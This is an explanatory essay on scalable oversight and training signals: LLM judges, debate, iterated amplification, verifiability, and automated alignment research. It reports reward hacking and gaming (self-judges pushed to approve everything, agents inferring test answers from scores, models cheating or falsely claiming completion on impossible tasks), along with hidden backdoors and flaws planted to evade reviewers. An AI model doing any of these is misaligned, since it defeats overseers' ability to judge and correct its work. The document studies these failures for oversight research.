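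The larger judge approved 86 per cent of the requirements that a reply met and 29 per cent of those that it failed, a difference of 57 percentage points. When it judged the whole reply at once, the difference was only 26 points, because it approved just 55 per cent of correct replies. A noisy reward can still train a model well if good answers score higher on average. But the model may find a style of answer that the judge nearly always approves, whether or not it is correct. Averages measured before training do not rule this out.

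A drawback of partial credit is that an incomplete solution can earn almost the full reward. With a checklist of one question per customer, a delivery route that serves 49 out of 50 customers would get 98 per cent of it. *Soft-SVeRL* proves that splitting the judgment into separate questions brings training closer to the ideal update under certain conditions, including that the judge's errors on different questions are independent and that incomplete replies don't get too much credit.

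The researchers also tried having Command R7B judge its own replies during training. Training then changes the judge as well as the answers, so it can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient. The IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent in 400 steps, which the researchers attribute to the judge answering "yes" to almost everything. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, saw a cruder version of this problem in a toy project in which a small model graded its own answers from 0 to 9. In one of 60 runs, the model learned to write that its answer was complete, well structured and worth "a full Band 10/10".

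*Soft-SVeRL* counters the drift by also training the model to judge its own recent replies and examples with known verdicts, and by penalizing "yes" verdicts on replies that failed overall. This removed the need for a separate judge during training. With eight verdicts per question, the score rose only 3.1 points, to 77.0 per cent, after 100 steps, and the gain depended on examples that someone else had already judged correctly.

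## Which tasks an overseer can reward without being able to do them

When no program can check whether a result is what people want, a person or another AI system, called the *overseer*, has to supply the training signal. An overseer can sometimes reward good work without being able to do it, just as someone who can't find the shortest tour can still add up the length of a given one. *Scalable oversight* is the search for methods that work even when the overseer can't do a task or fully judge the result without help.

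### Where the training signal comes from

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what can produce the training signal, whether that signal is a label or a reward. It calls the signal algorithmic if a program can compute it, and human if a person can demonstrate the task or judge the result. If neither is possible, it calls the task "beyond human scale".

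| | Algorithmic | Human | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Rewards | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

The TSP belongs in the first column, but it fits the bottom row more reliably, because a program can compute the length of a tour of any size but can supply optimal tours only for problems that an exact solver can handle. If the route should also be pleasant to drive, the task moves to the second column, because a person has to judge it.

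A transit system is harder to judge than a route. Nobody can tell from the plans how well it will serve a city, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that outcome data would take about ten years to arrive. In such cases people often use a quicker measure instead, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a model that maximizes those ratings may learn to manipulate the users.

### Computing, checking and debating

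*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares these kinds of supervision to complexity classes by replacing the human overseer with a fast program H that answers yes or no. In the table, q is the question, ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y".

| What the overseer does | Formula | Class | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the answer | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
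| Checks a proposed answer | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Judges an answer and one objection | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round game |
| Judges a long debate | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Game with a variable number of rounds |

The TSP with a target length is in the second row, where x is a tour and H adds up its length. Debate, in the third row, can also settle whether a tour is optimal. Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate whether the shortest tour of the four cities has length 18. Alice has to name a tour of length 18, and Bob wins by naming the one of length 14. If they debate whether the shortest tour has length 14, Alice names that tour and Bob can't name a shorter one. In either debate, the judge has to add up the lengths of at most two tours.

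Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear every argument about every destination, because each debater picks the strongest reply to the last statement. A debate follows one path through a tree of possible arguments that may be far too large for anyone to read.

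PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, however long it takes. It contains all of NP. Irving and colleagues show that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge that reaches the right answer when the debate is played perfectly.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows the second figure is wrong and challenges it. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second figure again, and two more splits lead to the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can test. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, a hundred splits are enough, although no judge could check them all one by one.

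### What the analogy assumes

The most important assumption is that training finds the best-scoring answer. Irving and colleagues assume the models have unlimited computing power, so in the second row a model produces a good answer whenever one exists. In practice, an overseer can instantly check the secret AES key, but nobody knows how to train a model to find it. The table therefore sorts questions by what an overseer's verdicts could reward, even though a model may be unable to learn the answers. Irving and colleagues call the comparisons "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

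A debate guarantees a correct verdict only if both sides play perfectly. If Alice claims that a tour of 1,000 cities is the shortest possible and Bob can't find a shorter one, the judge will rule for Alice, even though Bob's search may have missed one.

The judge in the analogy is also a program that applies its rules without error, but a human judge may reject a true argument because it contradicts something they already believe. Irving and colleagues therefore rest their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and say only experiments can show where this holds.

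The first row's condition for labels is slightly too strict. An overseer can sometimes produce labeled questions they couldn't have answered, by choosing an answer first and deriving the question from it, as Lample and Charton did for integration. A theorem by Yehuda and colleagues limits which questions a fast generator of this kind can cover, but the covered questions may still include some outside P.

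Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network trained to recognize digits from a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and argued for different digits, one of them honestly, by taking turns revealing a pixel to the judge. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six random pixels and 88.9 per cent with six pixels from a debate. In those debates, the liar had to name a false digit at the start. When the liar could instead win if the judge chose any wrong digit, accuracy was 74.4 per cent.

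The debaters in this experiment chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, without any learning. The result is therefore evidence about debates between strong players, but it doesn't show whether training would produce such players.

### Helping the overseer with copies of the model

Christiano and colleagues propose *iterated amplification*, a different method for tasks beyond human scale. It assumes that a person who can't do a large task can still break it into smaller ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person could ask separately about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. At the lowest level, the person only has to decide whether a line in a log file looks suspicious.

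The method alternates between two steps. In *amplification*, the overseer splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the overseer combines the answers. In *distillation*, the model learns to answer the whole question by itself. The improved model then helps the overseer with harder questions.

One of Christiano and colleagues' test problems shows how this builds up. A table lists which item follows each of 64 items, and the task is to find the item k steps after a given one. The overseer can look up single steps, so it can answer for two or three steps without help. Once the model has learned those answers, the overseer can handle six steps by asking the model where three steps lead and then where three more lead from there. Each round roughly doubles the number of steps the overseer can handle, from 3 to 7, 15, 31 and 63.

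The experiments covered five problems of this kind, including finding the shortest path between two points in a network. Models trained with amplification learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computing. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the problem.

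However, the overseer in these experiments was a short program that split every question correctly. The experiments are good evidence that a model can learn from its own earlier answers without the process breaking down, but no evidence that people can split up real tasks such as designing a transit system.

Errors can also build up. Suppose each question needs two correct answers from the level below, the answers at the lowest level are right 99 per cent of the time, and the model copies every error. After five levels, an answer depends on 32 answers from the lowest level and is right only about 72 per cent of the time.

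A correct way of splitting a task doesn't guarantee that a model can learn the task. The Held–Karp method splits the TSP correctly, but for 100 cities distillation would have to train a network to produce, in one run, the result of more than 10³⁴ steps. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) point out in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that this is not possible in general, but that a good approximation can still be valuable. For example, AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, compresses an enormous tree of possible games into a network that plays very well, though not perfectly.

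### Copying the overseer or seeking its approval

In distillation, the model can either copy the amplified overseer's answers or learn to give answers that the overseer rates highly. Christiano and colleagues used copying in their experiments but expected many important applications to use rewards.

In *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019), William Saunders, posting as William_S, argued that the choice makes little difference in principle. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x, and S(x) the amplified overseer's reply when asked how good x is. He compared two updates.

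1. For imitation, start with the model's own answer and draw more answers from the set of all possible ones. Keep whichever has the highest S, call it x*, and change the model in the direction ∇p(x*), which makes x* more likely.
2. For reinforcement learning, draw one answer x from the model and change the model in the direction S(x) ∇log p(x). This is REINFORCE without a baseline.

Saunders claimed that with perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both updates lead to the answer with the highest S. The first does so because, with enough draws, x* is the best answer there is, and training moves all the probability to it. The second also favours higher-scoring answers on average, but it reaches the best one only if the model keeps sampling it and training doesn't get stuck on a worse one. The assumption of perfect distillation has to rule out these failures.

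The updates behave very differently when computation is limited. The first update draws from all possible answers, so its chance of drawing the shortest 20-city tour is about one in 6 × 10¹⁶. Saunders expected imitation to be faster when human examples give the model a good start, and reinforcement learning to be faster when the examples are poor or hard to reproduce. He was most optimistic about combining the two methods.

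Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the post that both updates are really reinforcement learning. If you replace S with any other reward, the first update searches randomly for high-reward candidates and trains the model on the best one. Self-labelling works the same way, except that it draws its candidates from the model. Shah suggested that for true imitation, the amplified overseer should answer many questions itself and the model should train on those answers.

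The objection seems right, and it limits Saunders's claim. In the traveling salesman problem, Shah's version corresponds to training on tours from a solver, and both of Saunders's updates correspond to training on tour length. A model that copied the solver perfectly would repeat its errors, but a model trained on length could in principle find shorter tours. The two approaches agree only if the overseer would rate its own answer highest.

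Wei Dai, another commenter, wrote that an overseer might deliberately search only a few possibilities because a wider search could turn up something dangerous, and that a faithful copy of the overseer would keep that limit. Saunders replied that he had meant a version where the overseer may search as widely as it likes. He wrote that telling people to search less might work but could make the system less capable, and that nobody had yet worked out what a safe limited search would look like.

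Shah also asked why anyone would need reinforcement learning when the overseer rates an answer immediately. Christiano replied that the model writes its answer one word at a time, so a method like REINFORCE still has to use one rating to adjust many choices. He usually imagined using reinforcement learning for distillation.

### Answers that fool the overseer

Wei Dai worried mainly about long training. If the overseer gives high ratings to some answers that aren't good, the model will sooner or later sample one during training, and the reward will make it more likely. Eventually the model may give such answers most of the time.

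Copying an overseer and seeking its approval differ most in how the overseer's mistakes affect the model. If an overseer gives bad answers to 1 per cent of questions, a model that copies it well will also be wrong about 1 per cent of the time. But if the overseer overrates only one answer in a million, and rates it above every good answer, a model that maximizes the overseer's rating will end up giving that answer almost every time. In the travelling salesman problem, a checker that scores tours by length and adds correctly never overrates one, so longer training can only favour shorter tours.

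Wei Dai suggested *quantilization* as a possible remedy. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-rated part of some ordinary set of answers, such as the top 1 per cent. If one answer in a million fools the overseer, such answers make up at most one in 10,000 of the top 1 per cent. Like GRPO's penalty, quantilization limits how often equally rare brilliant answers are chosen.

Saunders agreed that the problem exists and thought it affects both of his updates. One of the two hopes he offered was that the overseer could evaluate each new answer more thoroughly as training goes on. Suppose every sample has a one-in-a-million chance of fooling the overseer. After a million samples, the chance that at least one has fooled it is 63 per cent. But if the overseer's extra effort reduces the chance for the nth sample to one in a million divided by n², the chance that any sample fools it stays below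 two in a million however long training lasts.

As Saunders noted, this works only if enough computing power exposes every misleading answer. More computing power would help an overseer find a subtle mistake in step 400 of an argument, but it wouldn't help one who doesn't know that a shop closes at 11:00. His other hope was an overseer so strict that it accepts no bad answers, though it also rejects many good ones. He described both as promises that somebody still had to fulfill.

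Richard Möhn, an independent researcher, wanted to measure how an overseer's mistakes affect amplification. He planned to add errors to the overseer in Christiano and colleagues' program, then change the program to train on rewards instead of copying, and add errors again. His first experiments used a tiny model on easy tasks and still relied on copying. The most encouraging result was that the model learned to be more reliable than its overseer. Möhn wrote that the other results either confirmed that he understood the program or were useless because of his mistakes.

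A model can become more reliable than its overseer if the overseer's errors are random. When an overseer gives the right answer nine times out of ten and its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer is still the most common one, and a model can learn to give it every time. Irving and colleagues make the same exception when they write that imitation can't go beyond its training data. Random errors in ratings also average out over many samples. Wei Dai worries about consistent errors, which don't average out. Möhn never published results with rewards. Christiano had paid for nine months of Möhn's work, but two funds rejected his later applications, and Möhn explained why he was giving up in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020).

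### Debaters who have to learn

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described one difficulty with assuming perfect play in debate, which they called the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. An honest debater may know that a claim is false without being able to show why. Suppose a liar presents an argument with a thousand steps, one of them wrong. If the honest debater can't find the wrong step and challenges one at random, the chance of picking it is one in a thousand.

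Theorists have changed the rules of debate to try to deal with such problems. Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination, which lets a debater question the opponent about earlier statements. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions can be exponentially long. The paper itself instead borrows from interactive proofs in which the honest side, as well as the judge, needs only a moderate amount of computing. This is more realistic than assuming unlimited computing power, but a strategy that needs little computing to carry out may still be hard to learn.

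Experiments with debate have had mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that it did not make judges more accurate, but a 2023 experiment on the same kind of reading questions found that it did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is more relevant to the assumption about training, because its debaters learned by debating copies of themselves, and the judge became more accurate as a result. That is evidence that training can move debaters toward perfect play, at least on questions about a text, but not that it gets them close.

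In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theory of debate mostly left out learning. The honest side may have a winning strategy that the debaters cannot find. Lechner and colleagues also doubt that future AI will solve the hardest instances of NP-hard problems. They think its advantage over people is more likely to come from what it has learned about the instances that occur in the world.

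Lechner and colleagues model two debaters who face a series of yes/no questions. One debater proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and the judge rules whether the arguments prove it. The debaters don't know the judge's rules in advance, only a set of possible rules. They never see the true answers, so they have to learn from the verdicts alone. The researchers count how often the proposed answer is wrong.

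They found that in some cases, opposing debaters can't learn the right answers at all, while two debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A debater who only wants to win has no reason to make the argument that would reveal most about the judge's rules, whereas a cooperative one can raise objections just to find out how the judge responds.

Each error by the judge can also lead to many mistakes by the learner. For every d greater than 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that the best cooperative method learns with d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge may be wrong in k rounds, every method can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k, which is on the order of a thousand when d = 10 and k = 100. In ordinary learning, where the learner is told the answer after each guess, the best methods make about k mistakes plus a smaller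 term that grows with the square root of k. Their error rate therefore approaches the rate of wrong feedback, while in debate the error rate may stay many times higher.

Lechner and colleagues built these worst cases to show what can go wrong, so they don't predict how often a typical debate would fail. But they show that even if an overseer is right 99 per cent of the time, a model trained on its verdicts may be right much less often.

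## Whether judging advanced AI work resembles checking a tour

Adding up a tour's length is easy, but proving that no shorter tour exists is hard. Researchers who hope to hand research over to AI, including AI safety research, disagree about whether judging that research would be more like the first task or the second.

### The case that judging is easier

Jan Leike has led research on supervising AI at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he argues that judging work is easier than producing it in most fields, including *alignment research*, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. If so, AI systems can propose the research while people judge it.

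Besides the complexity analogy, he points to everyday cases. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. He also gives exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is yours, and shoppers can't judge food supplements without a laboratory.

His figures for academic research come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had two committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes at least a thousand hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet the committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject.

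Agreement on 77 per cent of papers is less impressive than it sounds, because NeurIPS rejects most papers. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of them, the two would have agreed on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5 per cent. At that acceptance rate, 77 per cent agreement means each committee rejected nearly half of the papers the other accepted. Leike puts agreement on the strongest papers at 94 per cent, but two committees can also agree because they made the same mistake.

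Leike's second argument, which he repeated in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), is that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, people couldn't convince each other of a good idea, and everyone would have to discover it separately. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) points out a gap in this kind of argument. The argument shows that people can judge research by other people, who they often have good reason to believe are trying their best. They may have no such evidence about a model, so they would have to judge its work more strictly on its content.

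### Five properties of a checkable task

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned the idea into a rule about training. His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
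3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict closely follows the quality of the solution, so there is little noise.
5. The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

The table applies these properties to five tasks.

| Task | Agreement on what is good | Speed | Many at once | Noise | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tour | Yes, shorter is better | One pass | Yes | None | By length |
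| Machine-checked proof | Yes, once the statement is fixed | Seconds to hours | Yes | Almost none | No, pass or fail |
| Software with tests | Only about what the tests cover | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Depends on what the tests miss | By tests passed |
| Research report | Partial | Hours to days | Only with enough experts | High | Rough |
| Plan for making an AI system safe | Little | Perhaps only after release | Hardly | Unknown | Only by indirect measures |

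Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it. An answer key lets anyone mark a mathematics contest, and good tests let people check code without reading it. But someone has to know what belongs in the key, and for a safety plan, working that out is much of the problem.

The law is a rule of thumb, since Wei gives no units for ease or verifiability. He also restricts his strongest prediction, that AI will solve every easily verified task, to tasks that are possible to solve. This restriction matters because being able to check a guess quickly doesn't help anyone find a secret AES key.

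As evidence, Wei observes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to check. He adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because it leaves few benchmarks on which AI could have failed at hard-to-check work.

### A proof of 17 million lines

The strongest case for Wei's law so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean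 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both this proof and a shorter version with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Reading the proof at one line per second, without sleep, would take more than six months. People can know that the hypothesis is true without reading the proof, as long as they make sure that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program works. This is like checking a tour's length, except that the proof is much longer than a tour.

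Two months earlier, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, had published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want. Lean can test whether a proof is correct with almost no noise, but it doesn't test whether the proof explains anything.

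A checker could also reward short proofs. The shorter version, posted on 25 November, has 76,000 lines and would take 21 hours to read at the same speed. But length is a proxy too, since a short proof can be as hard to understand as a long one.

### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Some things are much easier to make than to check. Anyone can write a program that prints one word and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to an open conjecture stops only if the conjecture is false. Wei gives a more ordinary example, a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

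These examples also show a selection effect in the appeal to P and NP, because NP contains only problems whose yes answers are easy to check. Even if P ≠ NP, we can't infer from that how easy it is to check work outside NP.

Supporters of Leike's view can reply that an overseer doesn't have to accept every correct solution. Someone who needs a program that stops can insist that every loop run a fixed number of times and send back anything less clear, so they don't need a method that decides whether every possible program stops. This is a good reply when the worker can find a clear solution. Otherwise, the overseer has to reject good work or accept work that nobody can follow.

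Another reply is that checking an answer to a fixed yes/no question is never harder than solving the question, because the checker can ignore the proposed proof and solve it directly. That is true, but it doesn't help an overseer who can't solve it.

The difficulty of checking also depends on whether the claim is that something exists or that it doesn't. A single input that breaks into a program shows that it has a security hole, and anyone can confirm this by running the program on that input. Showing that the program has no hole means accounting for every possible input, just as proving a tour optimal means ruling out every shorter one. A plan for making an AI system safe depends on a claim of this harder kind, that the system won't cause a disaster in any situation it is likely to encounter.

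Leike proposes having a second model look for flaws, so that the overseer only has to confirm the ones it finds. In the 2023 talk, he describes this as a series of levels. People can judge level-one work alone, level-two work with an assistant trained on level one, and so on. He acknowledges that it is hard to know which level a piece of work is on, and therefore when to trust the assistant.

Finding every flaw this way is unlikely. If a program has ten flaws and the assistant has an 80 per cent chance of finding each, it finds all ten only 11 per cent of the time. For training, though, catching some flaws may be enough. Suppose a model's reward rises by 1 when the overseer misses a hidden flaw and falls by 10 when the overseer catches it. Hiding flaws then lowers the model's average reward once the overseer catches more than one in eleven. But this assumes that all flaws are about equally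 easy to catch, and training favours the ones that the overseer hardly ever catches. A single such flaw in a safety plan could cause a disaster.

Leike described two experiments at OpenAI in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). In the first, people inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding questions, and a critic model learned to point them out. It missed fewer bugs than ChatGPT did. In the second, people judged whether code written by a model was correct, without running it. Those who had the critic's help were more accurate on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

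The second experiment used school mathematics. One model tried to convince a small verifier of correct solutions, another tried to convince it of wrong ones, and the verifier learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution also judged the first model's work faster and more accurately. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. Rewarding a model for what a program can check can therefore make the rest of its work harder for people to check. Training for clarity avoided this, but the model solved fewer problems than it could have.

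### Hidden flaws and honest mistakes

Leike acknowledges that a flaw is much harder to find if someone has hidden it. A model that writes training code could plant a *backdoor*, a secret trigger for bad behaviour, just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. Reviewers also can't simply run the code to see what it does, because it may be harmful. He writes that in that case it could be easier to write new code than to find the flaw.

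Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that research by AI could be dangerously wrong even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. They call a task *crisp* if experts can reliably agree on the right answer, and *fuzzy* if there is no clear standard. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. They are concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is consistently wrong in the same direction.

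One such task is to combine evidence. Suppose a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and ten papers each report one test of it. A safe model passes every test, and a dangerous one passes each with probability 1/2. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model passes all ten once in 1,024 times, so ten passes reduce the probability of danger to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption, which has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and that if it is false, every model passes every test. A dangerous model then passes all ten about 5.1 per cent of the time, and the probability of danger after ten passes is about 4.8 per cent, almost 50 times as high. Each paper may be sound if the assumption holds, so reviewing them one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

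Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why such errors may be harder to find in research done by AI than in research done by humans. Training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. Some of the mistakes are also strange. An AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

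Human science has the same weaknesses, but scientists can correct their errors over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory showed otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an error, because a mistaken safety verdict could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

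Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests of how models behave when a coding task is impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of attempts, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent. No model can honestly complete an impossible task, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes milder forms of the problem in everyday use, such as overselling results and playing down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get harder.

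### Research that experts have to judge

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In some fields, they can measure progress with a number, such as a model's prediction error, which engineers try to reduce. In what he calls normal science, such as physics or biology, experts have to interpret results, but they can keep correcting their views using experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can do little more than think and argue, and often never agree.

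He argues that much alignment research is like normal science, so people should be able to judge it reasonably well. He is more worried about the conceptual part, which includes overall safety strategies. He proposes automating the experimental part first, then using that automated research to find out which methods of oversight work. He also notes that companies have a strong commercial reason to solve the problem of judging AI work, because they face it in most fields they want to automate.

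*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) shows how much can depend on expert judgment. Epoch, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its own employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65 per cent, even though the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

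Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If a model with this bias supplied the reward, training would reinforce the faults it misses in its own work. Epoch's tasks come from a single organization, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), published the same month, METR tested public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that the models succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that models have also improved on hard-to-score tasks. This suggests that some of what models learn from checkable work carries over to other work, so a task's checkability doesn't fully determine how fast AI improves at it. But it is harder to be certain how much models have improved at work that is less checkable.

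### Alignment research with a score

Some alignment research does come with a number. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents work on how a weak model can train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people training AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's result − weak teacher's result) / (result with correct labels − weak teacher's result).

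If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a student that reaches 75 per cent has recovered 0.75 of the 20-point gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 on the same task in five days, for about $18,000.

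The researchers report that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with the ideas would have. This directly supports Leike's view, though it comes from only one project. The researchers expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify.

The score needed more supervision than the ideas did. Some agents worked out the correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers foresaw none of the tricks the agents found, and they recommend testing ideas on entirely new data. When they did this with two of the ideas, the best one also worked on mathematics and code, while the other failed on code. A third idea, tried on one of Anthropic's production models, gave an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

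*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the approach to ten faults that benchmarks can measure, such as deception and flattery. For seven of them, 28 experienced researchers also proposed methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could improve their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, so people had to choose several good benchmarks.

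Leike finds such scores encouraging in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He writes that Anthropic's team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing its oversight research on them for much of 2025. But he thinks much of alignment research doesn't require such tasks, and that people will still be able to follow the work of an AI that does research at their own level. A commenter on the post objected that crisp work also involves fuzzy judgments. An agent that runs an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to report, and the commenter argued that double-checking all of these choices is impractical.

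### Training a judge on easier problems

If people can judge only easier work, they could train a model on their judgments and hope it judges harder work well. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* on contest mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained a model to classify each step of a solution as right or wrong, using only problems from levels 1 to 3, then applied it to all five levels.

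The judge was good at choosing among solutions. A model with 34 billion parameters wrote 1,024 solutions per problem, and each counted as a vote for its answer, weighted by the judge's score. This solved 52.5 per cent of 500 test problems, while unweighted voting among 256 solutions solved at most 46.0 per cent. The larger number of solutions may explain some of the difference, but the judge also helped when the numbers were equal, especially on the hard problems. When a similar judge for code, trained on introductory problems, picked the best of 16 programs, the share of interview-level problems solved rose from 3.3 to 10.7 per cent.

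The judge was much less useful as a source of rewards. The table shows the percentage of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved on the first attempt. PPO is the policy gradient method described earlier, and DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewards | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
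| PPO on all problems | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO on easy problems only | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO on all problems | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

The model's score rose from 28.8 to 34.0 per cent, a gain of 26 problems, of which only about three were hard. Sun and colleagues stress that this beats the 33.0 per cent of an earlier model trained on every level. DPO did just as well without any hard problems, and the model got worse at hard problems when the judge scored those too. This is probably because training pushes the model toward whatever the judge overrates, while a vote among many solutions limits the harm from any one misjudged answer.

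Later results are also mixed. In his 2024 talk, Leike reported that on standard language tasks, strong models often outperformed the weak models that trained them, but they barely did so at judging replies. Wen and colleagues used coding data that included a test on harder problems than those in training, and one of the two ideas they tried there succeeded.

These researchers could measure success because someone already knew the right answers to the hard problems. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody knows the right answers in the fuzziest parts of alignment research, so nobody can directly confirm that a judge trained on easier work is still right about this work. They suggest practising on work whose quality is known but hidden from the judge. For example, non-experts could judge work that experts can mark, or models could attempt research problems that people solved after the models'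 training data ends.
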